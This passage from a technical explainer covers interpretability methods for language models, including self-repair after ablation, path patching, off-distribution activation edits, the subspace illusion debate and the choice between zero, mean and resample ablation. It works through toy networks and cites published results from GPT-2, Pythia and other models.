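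Gupta and colleagues then compared the Pythia models at the same amount of damage, 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and ended slightly above its original logit difference. The largest, with 12 billion, remained about 0.38 logits below its original. One reason is that the copy-suppression heads in the smallest model normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest can recover more when those heads suppress less. These figures come from templated prompts for a single task, and other behaviours may differ. A second model family, OPT, also showed less repair at larger sizes.

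### Is the repair a reaction?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later "backup" components were already responding to the earlier component before it was ablated, and that ablation only exposes this relationship. The word "backup" suggests instead that a component switches on when another fails.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1) and measured the contribution of units further on, such as single neurons. A unit that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight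 line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the upstream neurons, and γ is the unit's response to them. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the upstream signal fell. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the values at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This rules out an abrupt switch for most of these units, though other smooth curves would also fit. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the whole network.

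They also tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account reasonably well. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 logits before any ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. A head with a negative slope can still contribute positively in the normal run if "own" is large enough.

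Normalisation seems to play a small part in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

### Old information at other positions

An edit at one position doesn't directly change the stream at other positions. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the stream at the second "John" in our prompt after layer 6. The first "John" comes earlier in the text, so the edit can't change the stream there, and a head in layer 7 can still copy that name back into the edited position. Heads in layers 1 to 6 may also have copied information from the second "John" to later positions before the edit, and the edit doesn't remove those copies.

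Each attention head computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the stream at every position. The key helps determine how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value supplies the content they copy from it. During text generation, software normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. An edit after layer 6 changes the keys and values at the edited position from layer 7 onwards but leaves those of the first six layers intact.

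If a hook runs only while the model processes the prompt, the altered keys and values stay in the cache and influence every new token. If it runs only on new tokens, those tokens still attend to the unedited keys and values cached from the prompt.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the layers where information has to move between positions. Mamba is a recurrent network, but its 48 layers also add to a residual stream. To block this movement, they fed activations from an altered prompt into the part of each layer that carries information between tokens, then restored one layer at a time until the model reached about 90% accuracy. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. They caution that blocking some layers doesn't stop all influence from earlier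 tokens, because an unblocked layer can bring information about two tokens to the same position, where later layers can combine it.

### Single, repeated and constrained edits

Suppose an edit sets the coordinate along v to 5, and the next layer adds 2. After a single edit, the following layers read 7. If the experimenter resets the coordinate to 5 after every layer, old information can't build up again along v. But this also discards anything useful that later layers write there.

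When an additive edit is repeated at several layers, the shifts accumulate. Adding 4v after each of ten layers moves the coordinate along v by 40, plus any change the layers make in response. A strength that works at one layer may therefore be far too large when applied at all ten.

A third option is to edit once and hold some downstream components fixed. Holding all of them at their old outputs leaves only the direct effect. Holding a few shows how much those components were repairing. Gupta and colleagues did this after ablating retrieval heads, with the following losses in logits:

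| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss with all components free | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 12B model, the changes in the attention heads' direct contributions added up to only 0.07 logits of repair, but holding the selected backup heads at their old outputs increased the loss by 0.30, so the small total doesn't mean that the backup heads were inactive. In the 2.8B model, holding both groups produced a loss twice as large as the contribution removed. Holding a head is also an edit, and the components that aren't held respond to it too.

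Constrained patching is used to edit features that write to several layers. Adding such a feature's vector at every layer during the run risks counting its effect twice, because a later layer's output may already reflect the change at an earlier one. Constrained patching instead computes the altered MLP outputs once, starting from the unedited run, and holds the MLP blocks in a chosen range of layers at those values. Blocks after the range can respond to the edit, but the attention patterns, which set how strongly each position attends to the others, stay fixed at their original values.

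Suppose a researcher believes that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a word. If the researcher inferred the link from A to B from the model's weights, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, because the edit repeats the same linear calculation. The main test is whether C and the word's logit also fall, and C can respond only if the range of fixed layers ends before it. Fixing the attention patterns also hides any effect the edit would have on where heads attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for explaining those patterns in terms of features.

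### Patches that succeed by construction

The logits for the next token depend only on the residual stream at the last position after the final block. If an experimenter replaces that whole vector with the one from another run, the model must produce the other run's output.

The right answer to the source prompt about Tom and Anne is "Tom". Copying that prompt's final residual stream into the run on the John and Mary prompt makes the model answer "Tom", with the same probability for every token as in the source run. The two runs' outputs would also match in an untrained network, so the match isn't evidence about how the model represents names. Patching every layer guarantees the same match if the patch includes the stream after the last block.

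Patching just before the last layer leaves only one attention block that can bring in information from the John and Mary prompt. Patching earlier leaves more blocks that can do so, so a patch that still produces "Tom" is stronger evidence that the copied vector contains the information needed to produce that answer. Steering has a similar problem, because adding a large enough multiple of u after the last block will make "Mary" more probable than "John" by arithmetic alone.

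### Path patching

An ordinary edit reaches every later component that reads the stream. Path patching changes one component's output, the sender's, for only one chosen reader. The arithmetic is the same as for replacing a head's output, but the experimenter applies it only to the reader's input:

new input = old input − sender's old output + sender's new output

Suppose the reader's input has a coordinate of 7 along some direction, and the sender contributed 3 of that. If the sender contributes −1 on an altered prompt, the reader's new input has a coordinate of 7 − 3 + (−1) = 3. The stream keeps the value 7, which all other components read. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use this formula in Mamba. They copy the reader's input before changing it, because a change to the stream itself would also reach later layers. The reader's output may change in response, and that change does reach later layers.

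Heimersheim and Nanda show how patching a single path can separate two explanations that ordinary patching can't. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or A might write to the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching only the path from A to the final residual stream changes it only in the second.

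Gupta and colleagues used a version of path patching to examine backup heads. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected downstream heads while every other component still received it. Under full ablation, the backup heads' direct contribution increased on average. With only this path cut, it stayed about the same or fell slightly. Removing the signal from the backup heads' own inputs was therefore not enough to trigger their response, which evidently depended on changes that reached them through other components.

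## Edits that produce states the model never reaches

An edit can change the output as a hypothesis predicts even when the hypothesis is wrong about how the model works. Training fitted the later layers to activations that the model produces, but an edit may create an off-distribution state, an activation that the unedited model doesn't produce on the inputs under study. The later layers will still compute something from this state, but they may produce the predicted output through units that play no part in the normal computation.

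### Why swaps leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues show with a simple geometric argument that even a swap between two natural activations can create an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source activation is at (r, 0) and the target is at (0, r), so both are on the edge. Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

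√(r² + r²) = r√2

The edited activation is about 41% further out than any natural one. Each of its coordinates is ordinary, but the combination never occurs.

Such swaps always stay within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Similarly, a subspace swap is certain to stay within the natural set only if every value inside the subspace occurs with every value outside it. This condition fails when features inside the subspace are correlated with features outside it.

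The argument proves that some swaps leave the set, but not that most do. If the activations fill the disc evenly, about 90% of randomly chosen swaps stay inside it. Finding out how far real edits stray from the set therefore requires measurement.

Grant and colleagues measured how far edited activations were from natural ones for three editing methods. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they added difference-of-means vectors in 100 contexts and, separately, replaced 2,000 activations with their sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. They also examined 1,000 activations edited by distributed alignment search. For each method, they calculated the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance between two matched sets of natural activations.

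The autoencoder test discarded the reconstruction error, so it doesn't show how far clamping a feature moves activations from those the model normally produces when the experimenter keeps that error. Grant and colleagues point out that such divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid.

### A flip through a silent unit

To show how divergence can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand. An activation h with four entries feeds three hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the entries, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The rows of the weight matrix are:

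| Unit | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Constant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The score is the sum of the three units. The network answers "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is zero. Each class has two possible activations, listed here as case 1 and case 2. The class-A activations average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the class-B activations average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference of means is

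d = [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]

Adding d to each class-B activation should turn it into class A. In both cases the answer does flip:

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
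| B, case 1, plus d | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus d | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3. Its weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, but the sum is zero or negative on all four natural activations, so unit 3 never contributes to a natural class-A answer. Grant and colleagues call a route like this a hidden pathway.

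Only case 1 flips this way. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which also produces the answer for the first natural class-A input. The edited activation in case 2 is still off-distribution, since no natural class-A activation has a fourth entry of 0.5. The two edited activations are equally unnatural and both give the predicted answer, so an experimenter who records only the answers can't tell that case 1 relies on an otherwise inactive unit while case 2 relies on a normal one.

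### The same edit in another context

A hidden pathway can also change the answer in contexts that the experimenter didn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a fourth hidden unit, whose value c comes from the surrounding context, and with a third possible answer, class C. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the values of the original units, the scores are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

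The network gives the answer with the highest score, choosing A if A and B tie. In the edited case-1 activation, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are zero, so the scores are A = 0.25, B = 0.25 and C = c − 0.5. The network therefore answers A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is above 0.75.

On natural inputs u₃ is zero, so class C scores c − 1 and beats B's 0.25 only when c exceeds 1.25. Grant and colleagues give this threshold as 1, but that is only where C's score becomes positive. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network answers C, which the unedited network never does on natural inputs in that range. If c were near zero in every test prompt, the edit would appear only to turn B into A.

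The case-2 edit doesn't have this side effect because it gives the hidden units the same values as a natural class-A input. The model's answer therefore changes to C only above 1.25, as it does for the natural input.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence can't affect the result, because later computation ignores the direction in which the activation strayed. If W is the next weight matrix and n is a vector with Wn = 0, then

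W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh

The set of all such vectors is the null space of W, which can be large. The MLP blocks in GPT-2 small map 3,072 hidden values to the 768 entries of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the block's output.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to everything the model computes after the edit. Suppose later layers use only the sign of some coordinate, and this coordinate is about 7 when another feature is high and about 2 when that feature is low. Copying the 2 into an input where the other feature is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

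Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. The case-1 edit is good evidence that adding d makes the small network answer A in the tested context, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally recognises class A. A change in the null space of W leaves the product Wh unchanged but alters individual terms in the multiplication, so it can still support a false claim about which hidden unit carries a signal. Sometimes the divergence is the purpose of the experiment, as when a researcher moves an activation along a direction to check that the model ignores that direction.

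Grant and colleagues propose a way to classify a divergence when the claim concerns only the model's output. The experimenter fits a flat surface through natural activations close to the edited one and projects the edited activation onto that surface. The divergence is the vector that the projection removes. The experimenter then adds this vector to many natural activations and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output hardly changes.

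On the small network, the procedure's result depends on whether the experimenter compares answers or scores. In case 1, the divergence from class A is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the four natural activations changes some of the scores but none of the answers, so an experimenter who compares answers would label the edit with the hidden pathway harmless. In case 2, the divergence is (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Adding it changes the answer for the second class-B input to class A, so the same comparison labels the edit that used a normal unit harmful. Comparing scores labels both edits harmful.

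### The subspace illusion

Searching for a subspace makes the problem worse, because the search can select a direction for the effect it has in states the model never reaches. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens.

Take an activation with two coordinates. The first tracks a feature, with a value of 1 or −1, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 on every natural input. Now patch the activation (−1, 0) from a source activation (1, 0) along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The target's coordinate along v is −1/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1):

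(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The edit took the difference between the two inputs from the first coordinate, but the output changed because the second coordinate went from 0 to 1.

Swapping either coordinate alone would not change the output, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second has the same value for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Swapping both coordinates gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. So the swap along the diagonal has an effect that swapping the entire activation doesn't, and an experimenter can check for this mismatch.

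In a second example, swapping along a misleading direction gives the same output as the swap that seems correct. The network turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and applies the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x. The third hidden unit appears to carry the signal. With x = 1 and a source value of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

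Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the prompt repeats the first or the second name. The name-mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found it contributes little.

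Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They searched for directions that would make the model predict the repeated name when they swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. In the table, 0% means the swap left the logit difference unchanged, and 100% means it reduced the difference to zero.

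| What the swap replaced | Average fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

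Swapping one direction within the MLP activation removed almost half of the logit difference, even though swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero. They argue that this part shouldn't matter if the direction carries the signal faithfully. Swapping that one direction also made the MLP block write strongly along a residual-stream direction that controls where the name movers attend. The block's usual contribution there is smaller and has the opposite sign.

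The residual-stream result is more convincing because other evidence had already located the signal where the direction lies. Makelov and colleagues also calculated a direction from how the name movers' attention scores respond to changes in the stream, without searching for an effect on the answer. Swapping along it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. They conclude that a search over subspaces can find real structure, but that changing the model's outputs isn't sufficient evidence that it has.

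### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the results are facts about distributed representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. Natural activations usually vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good description of that variation will often overlap with the null space.

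Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test rejects directions it should accept. In the three-unit network, Makelov and colleagues treat the third hidden unit, (0, 0, 1), as the faithful direction. Part of this direction is in the null space of the output weights, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and a source value of 5, patching along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues patch along the shorter vector, the output rises only to 1.8. This is 20% of the full effect, so the test classifies the faithful direction as an illusion too.

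The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction requires a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 brings the output to 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the swap formula gives the opposite result. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't single out the misleading direction in the toy network. The output there depends on a single weighted sum, so removing the null-space part of the misleading direction also leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Rescaling therefore gives both directions their full effect, compared with 40% for the misleading direction and 20% for the faithful one without it.

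The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP block's output has 768 dimensions and different directions can leave different remainders. Makelov and colleagues swapped activations along the remainder's direction, so its length did not matter, and the effect still fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

In the toy network, the natural hidden activation for an output of 5 is (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), which differs from it by (−4, 0, 0). Swapping along the misleading direction produces (3, 2, 1), which differs by (−2, 2, −4). Both edited activations are off-distribution, but the output weights map both differences to zero, so they are equally harmless to a claim about the output. The distinction between them matters only for a claim about which hidden units carry the signal, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates would exchange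 the roles of the two directions.

In a transformer, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream. Because these are separate parts of the model, the claim that the MLP block carries the name-position signal is well defined, and the −8% result for the whole block is evidence against it. The block might still contain two copies of the signal that always cancel, in which case swapping one copy would expose a real representation. Grant and colleagues construct such a case with output weights (1, −1, 0.5, 0.5). The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. The first two entries cancel on every natural input, but copying only the second entry from the latter activation into the former gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which has an output of −1. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. Makelov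 and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP blocks between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all these blocks contain cancelling copies.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the evidence is weak. The MLP directions flipped between 0.0% and 4.2% of answers, whereas GPT-2 performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues report interchange intervention accuracies of about 85% in their own study of the language model Alpaca, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components usually contribute to one signal. Three components that each remove nearly half the difference would together flip an answer, but one of them rarely does so alone.

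Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different research practices. A researcher who accepts a subspace only when swaps reliably flip the answer would have rejected this MLP direction, but one who follows the common activation-patching practice of ranking components by their partial effects on the logit difference could easily have included it in the circuit.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

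One way to avoid the problem is to penalise unnatural activations while searching for the subspace. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss for this purpose. After a swap, the hypothesis specifies which value each variable should now have. The experimenter collects natural activations from inputs that really have those values and averages them to get a target, h_CL. For an edited activation ĥ, the loss is

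L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The search minimises this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, together with the usual loss for producing the predicted answer. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the subspaces the search identifies. They built a synthetic task with ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, added 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify the points. Along the two meaningful dimensions, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 when they searched with the ordinary loss and 0.007 when they used the counterfactual latent loss alone. Accuracy stayed above 99% with both losses.

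Lower divergence also went with better transfer to classes the search hadn't seen. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. The fitted slope was small, with a 0.025 reduction in divergence, the size of the improvement above, corresponding to a gain of about 0.9 percentage points. The runs used only three combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them.

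The target average may not be a natural activation. In the ReLU network, the two class-A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are zero at that point, and the network assigns it to class B.

Projection onto natural states has the same problem. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an edited activation onto the convex hull of the class-A activations, which contains all their weighted averages. In this network the hull is the line segment between the two class-A activations. Both edited activations project to its midpoint, the class-A average, which removes the flip to class A. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flip, but the projection also removes the case-2 flip, which used a normal unit, and would remove any other flip whose edited activation projected to the same point.

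A smaller divergence can still activate hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the fourth entry of the class-A average from 0 to −0.01 is enough to activate unit 3 and produce a class-A answer. A more direct check is to list the units that are active after the edit but never on natural inputs. In this network, the check flags case 1 but not case 2. However, many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so the experimenter has to decide how large a value counts as active. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating the edit in varied contexts.

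### Checking cosine similarity and length

Some researchers compare an edited activation with the original by cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the answer it had produced earlier, and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer by choosing one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Edits at the newline immediately after the answer changed the label. The same edits at the next token had no effect, so that token served as a control.

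To find the natural range, the researchers compared activations at the same position in pairs of different trials. The table gives the values at layer 25, where edits at the newline had the largest effect. The patching row compares the original activation with the one produced after they corrupted the answer.

| Edit | Cosine at newline | Cosine at control | Length ratio at newline | Length ratio at control |
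|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steering up, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Steering down, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Steering up, strength 5 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Steering down, strength 5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Corruption before patching | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Natural pairs, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |

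Kumaran and colleagues describe the drift from all these edits as well within the natural range. That is accurate for the cosines at strength 2, for patching and for mean ablation, but at strength 5 all four cosines fall below the natural lower bound. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of 7.3 degrees, twice the 3.6 degrees that corresponds to 0.998. The length ratios at strength 5 are inside the range but close to its limits. The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on the larger edit, because steering had an effect even at strength 1.

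The control position provides better evidence than the ranges do. Edits there caused about as much drift as edits at the newline, but restoring the original activation recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at the newline and −1.4% at the control. So a disturbance of this size doesn't change confidence at every position. The comparison doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only the newline's activation can reach.

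Cosine and length checks can also miss the subspace illusion. Suppose every activation has a shared part of length 100 in addition to the two coordinates from the earlier example. The natural activations are then (100, −1, 0) and (100, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The misleading swap turns the first into (100, 0, 1), which has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original. By both measures, the edited activation is at least as close to the original as the other natural activation is, but its last coordinate has a value that never occurs naturally. Gemma's activations may have the same problem, because even different questions and answers usually produced cosines of 0.998 or more. Measuring how far the edited activation is from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, as Grant and colleagues also do, would detect the change in this example.

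Another safeguard is a control edit that is just as artificial but leaves the property being tested unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's activation with one from another trial, the donor, matched for question and answer length. When the donor had a different level of confidence, the model's stated confidence shifted towards that level, and the shift was larger than the change produced by a donor with the same level. Both kinds of swap put a real activation into a run it didn't come from, so that mismatch alone can't explain the extra shift.

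## Replacing activations with their mean

An activation taken from a single donor trial brings that trial's details with it. Mean ablation uses the average of many donors instead, which smooths out the details that differ between them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the activation to replace, such as one head's output or the whole residual stream, at a given layer and position.
2. Choose a reference set of inputs.
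3. Run the model on each input in the set and average the chosen activation, entry by entry.
4. Run the model on a test prompt with a hook that substitutes the average.
5. Measure the change in the output, usually over many test prompts.

If a component's output on input x is a(x) and its average output is ā, the edit gives

new stream = old stream − a(x) + ā

Suppose the stream's coordinate along some direction is 7, and one head contributed 3 of that. If the head contributes 2 on average, mean ablation leaves 6, while zero ablation leaves 4. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and a deviation, a(x) = ā + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

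Replacing the whole residual stream at a position with its mean removes far more information than mean-ablating one head. After the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, the stream at one position is the sum of 79 terms: the embedding, 72 head outputs and 6 MLP outputs. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so replacing the stream with its mean sets all 79 terms to their means. The model loses everything at that position that varies across the reference set, usually including which token is there. Later layers can recover the lost information only by attending to other positions. Replacing the last position's stream after the final block makes the model give the same prediction for every prompt.

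A large effect from editing the whole residual stream at a position shows that the position held information the model's output depended on, but not which components wrote it. Ablating one component is more specific, but later components can compensate for its loss (self-repair), which hides its importance.

### The reference set decides what the edit removes

Mean ablation preserves any signal that is constant across the reference set. Suppose a head writes 4 along some direction when the prompt repeats a name, and 0 when it doesn't. Every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so the head's mean over those prompts is 4, and mean ablation leaves the signal intact. If the mean is instead taken over prompts with three different names, it is 0, and mean ablation removes the signal.

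Wang and colleagues made their reference prompts by filling their sentence templates with three unrelated names, as in "Peter and Jackie went to the store. Frank gave a bottle of milk to". These prompts keep the grammar of the originals but have no single right answer. If a head that copies names has its output replaced with the mean over these prompts, the new output is still name-like, because the head produces something name-like on every reference prompt, but it no longer indicates which name.

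They also averaged within each template separately. The ninth token might be a verb in one template and a name in another, so averaging across templates would also remove grammatical information. In their search for backup heads, Gong and colleagues instead averaged each head's activations over all token positions in 96 prompts, so their mean can't preserve what is specific to one position.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show why the choice of ablation matters, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs the tokens' positions, which it gets from the input through a single edge, meaning a connection from one component to another. Positions are the same for every input of a given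 length, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input of that length changes nothing the program uses, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit (the set of components and edges responsible for a behaviour) therefore depends on the ablation.

Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and one other compiled transformer. The algorithms replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the ablation and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

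They advise using zero ablation to find how a model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation to find how it chooses between names. A reader of their blog post about the paper, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, objected that ablating with a mean over ordinary web text would also work for the first purpose, and they agreed. Most web text doesn't call for a name next, so that mean wouldn't preserve the signal that a name comes next. A report of a mean ablation therefore needs to specify the reference set.

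### Ablating everything outside a circuit

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation mainly to test a complete explanation of how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Besides the name movers, it includes heads that detect that "John" has appeared before and heads that pass this information to the last position. The researchers mean-ablated every head outside the circuit at once, along with the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them.

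The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it. This test kept the MLP blocks intact. Ablating every MLP block after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the 87% measures how well the explanation covers the attention heads, not the whole model.

A circuit can pass this test while omitting heads that matter. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Omitting the negative name movers probably offset some of the drop from omitting other heads.

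The second test, for completeness, removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether they still perform similarly. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, each sufficient for the task. A circuit containing only one of them passes the first test. If we remove that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, but the model still succeeds using the other pathway.

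When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, from both the circuit and the model, the two scored similarly. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the model's original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, although most of these sets mix heads of several classes and have no obvious interpretation.

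Cancellation is a greater danger when an algorithm chooses which nodes to ablate. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that, in a large enough network, a search can produce almost any result by mean-ablating many important nodes whose effects cancel. The remaining circuit would score well without containing the mechanism.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

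Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input drawn from the reference set. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth choice, which is to search for the constant vector that changes the model's predictions least, on average over the task.

| Method | Replacement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Zero means that the component contributes nothing |
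| Mean ablation | The average over a reference set | Later layers treat the average as uninformative |
| Resample ablation | The value on another input from the set | A real value tests the model fairly even if it conflicts with the rest of the prompt |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that minimises the damage | The least harmful constant best represents the component's absence |

The argument against zero ablation is that later layers may rely on a component's average output as if it were a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides some support. It ablated units involved in grammatical agreement and compared the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. In five models with average activations very close to zero, the two sets of drops had correlations of 0.988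 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that zeroing one attention head reduced a sparse-autoencoder feature by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The author had already half drafted an account of a circuit in which that head drives the feature.

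In other cases, the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one made the model give the ordinary sum on every prompt, whether the replacement values were zeros, means from ordinary addition, or values chosen for each prompt.

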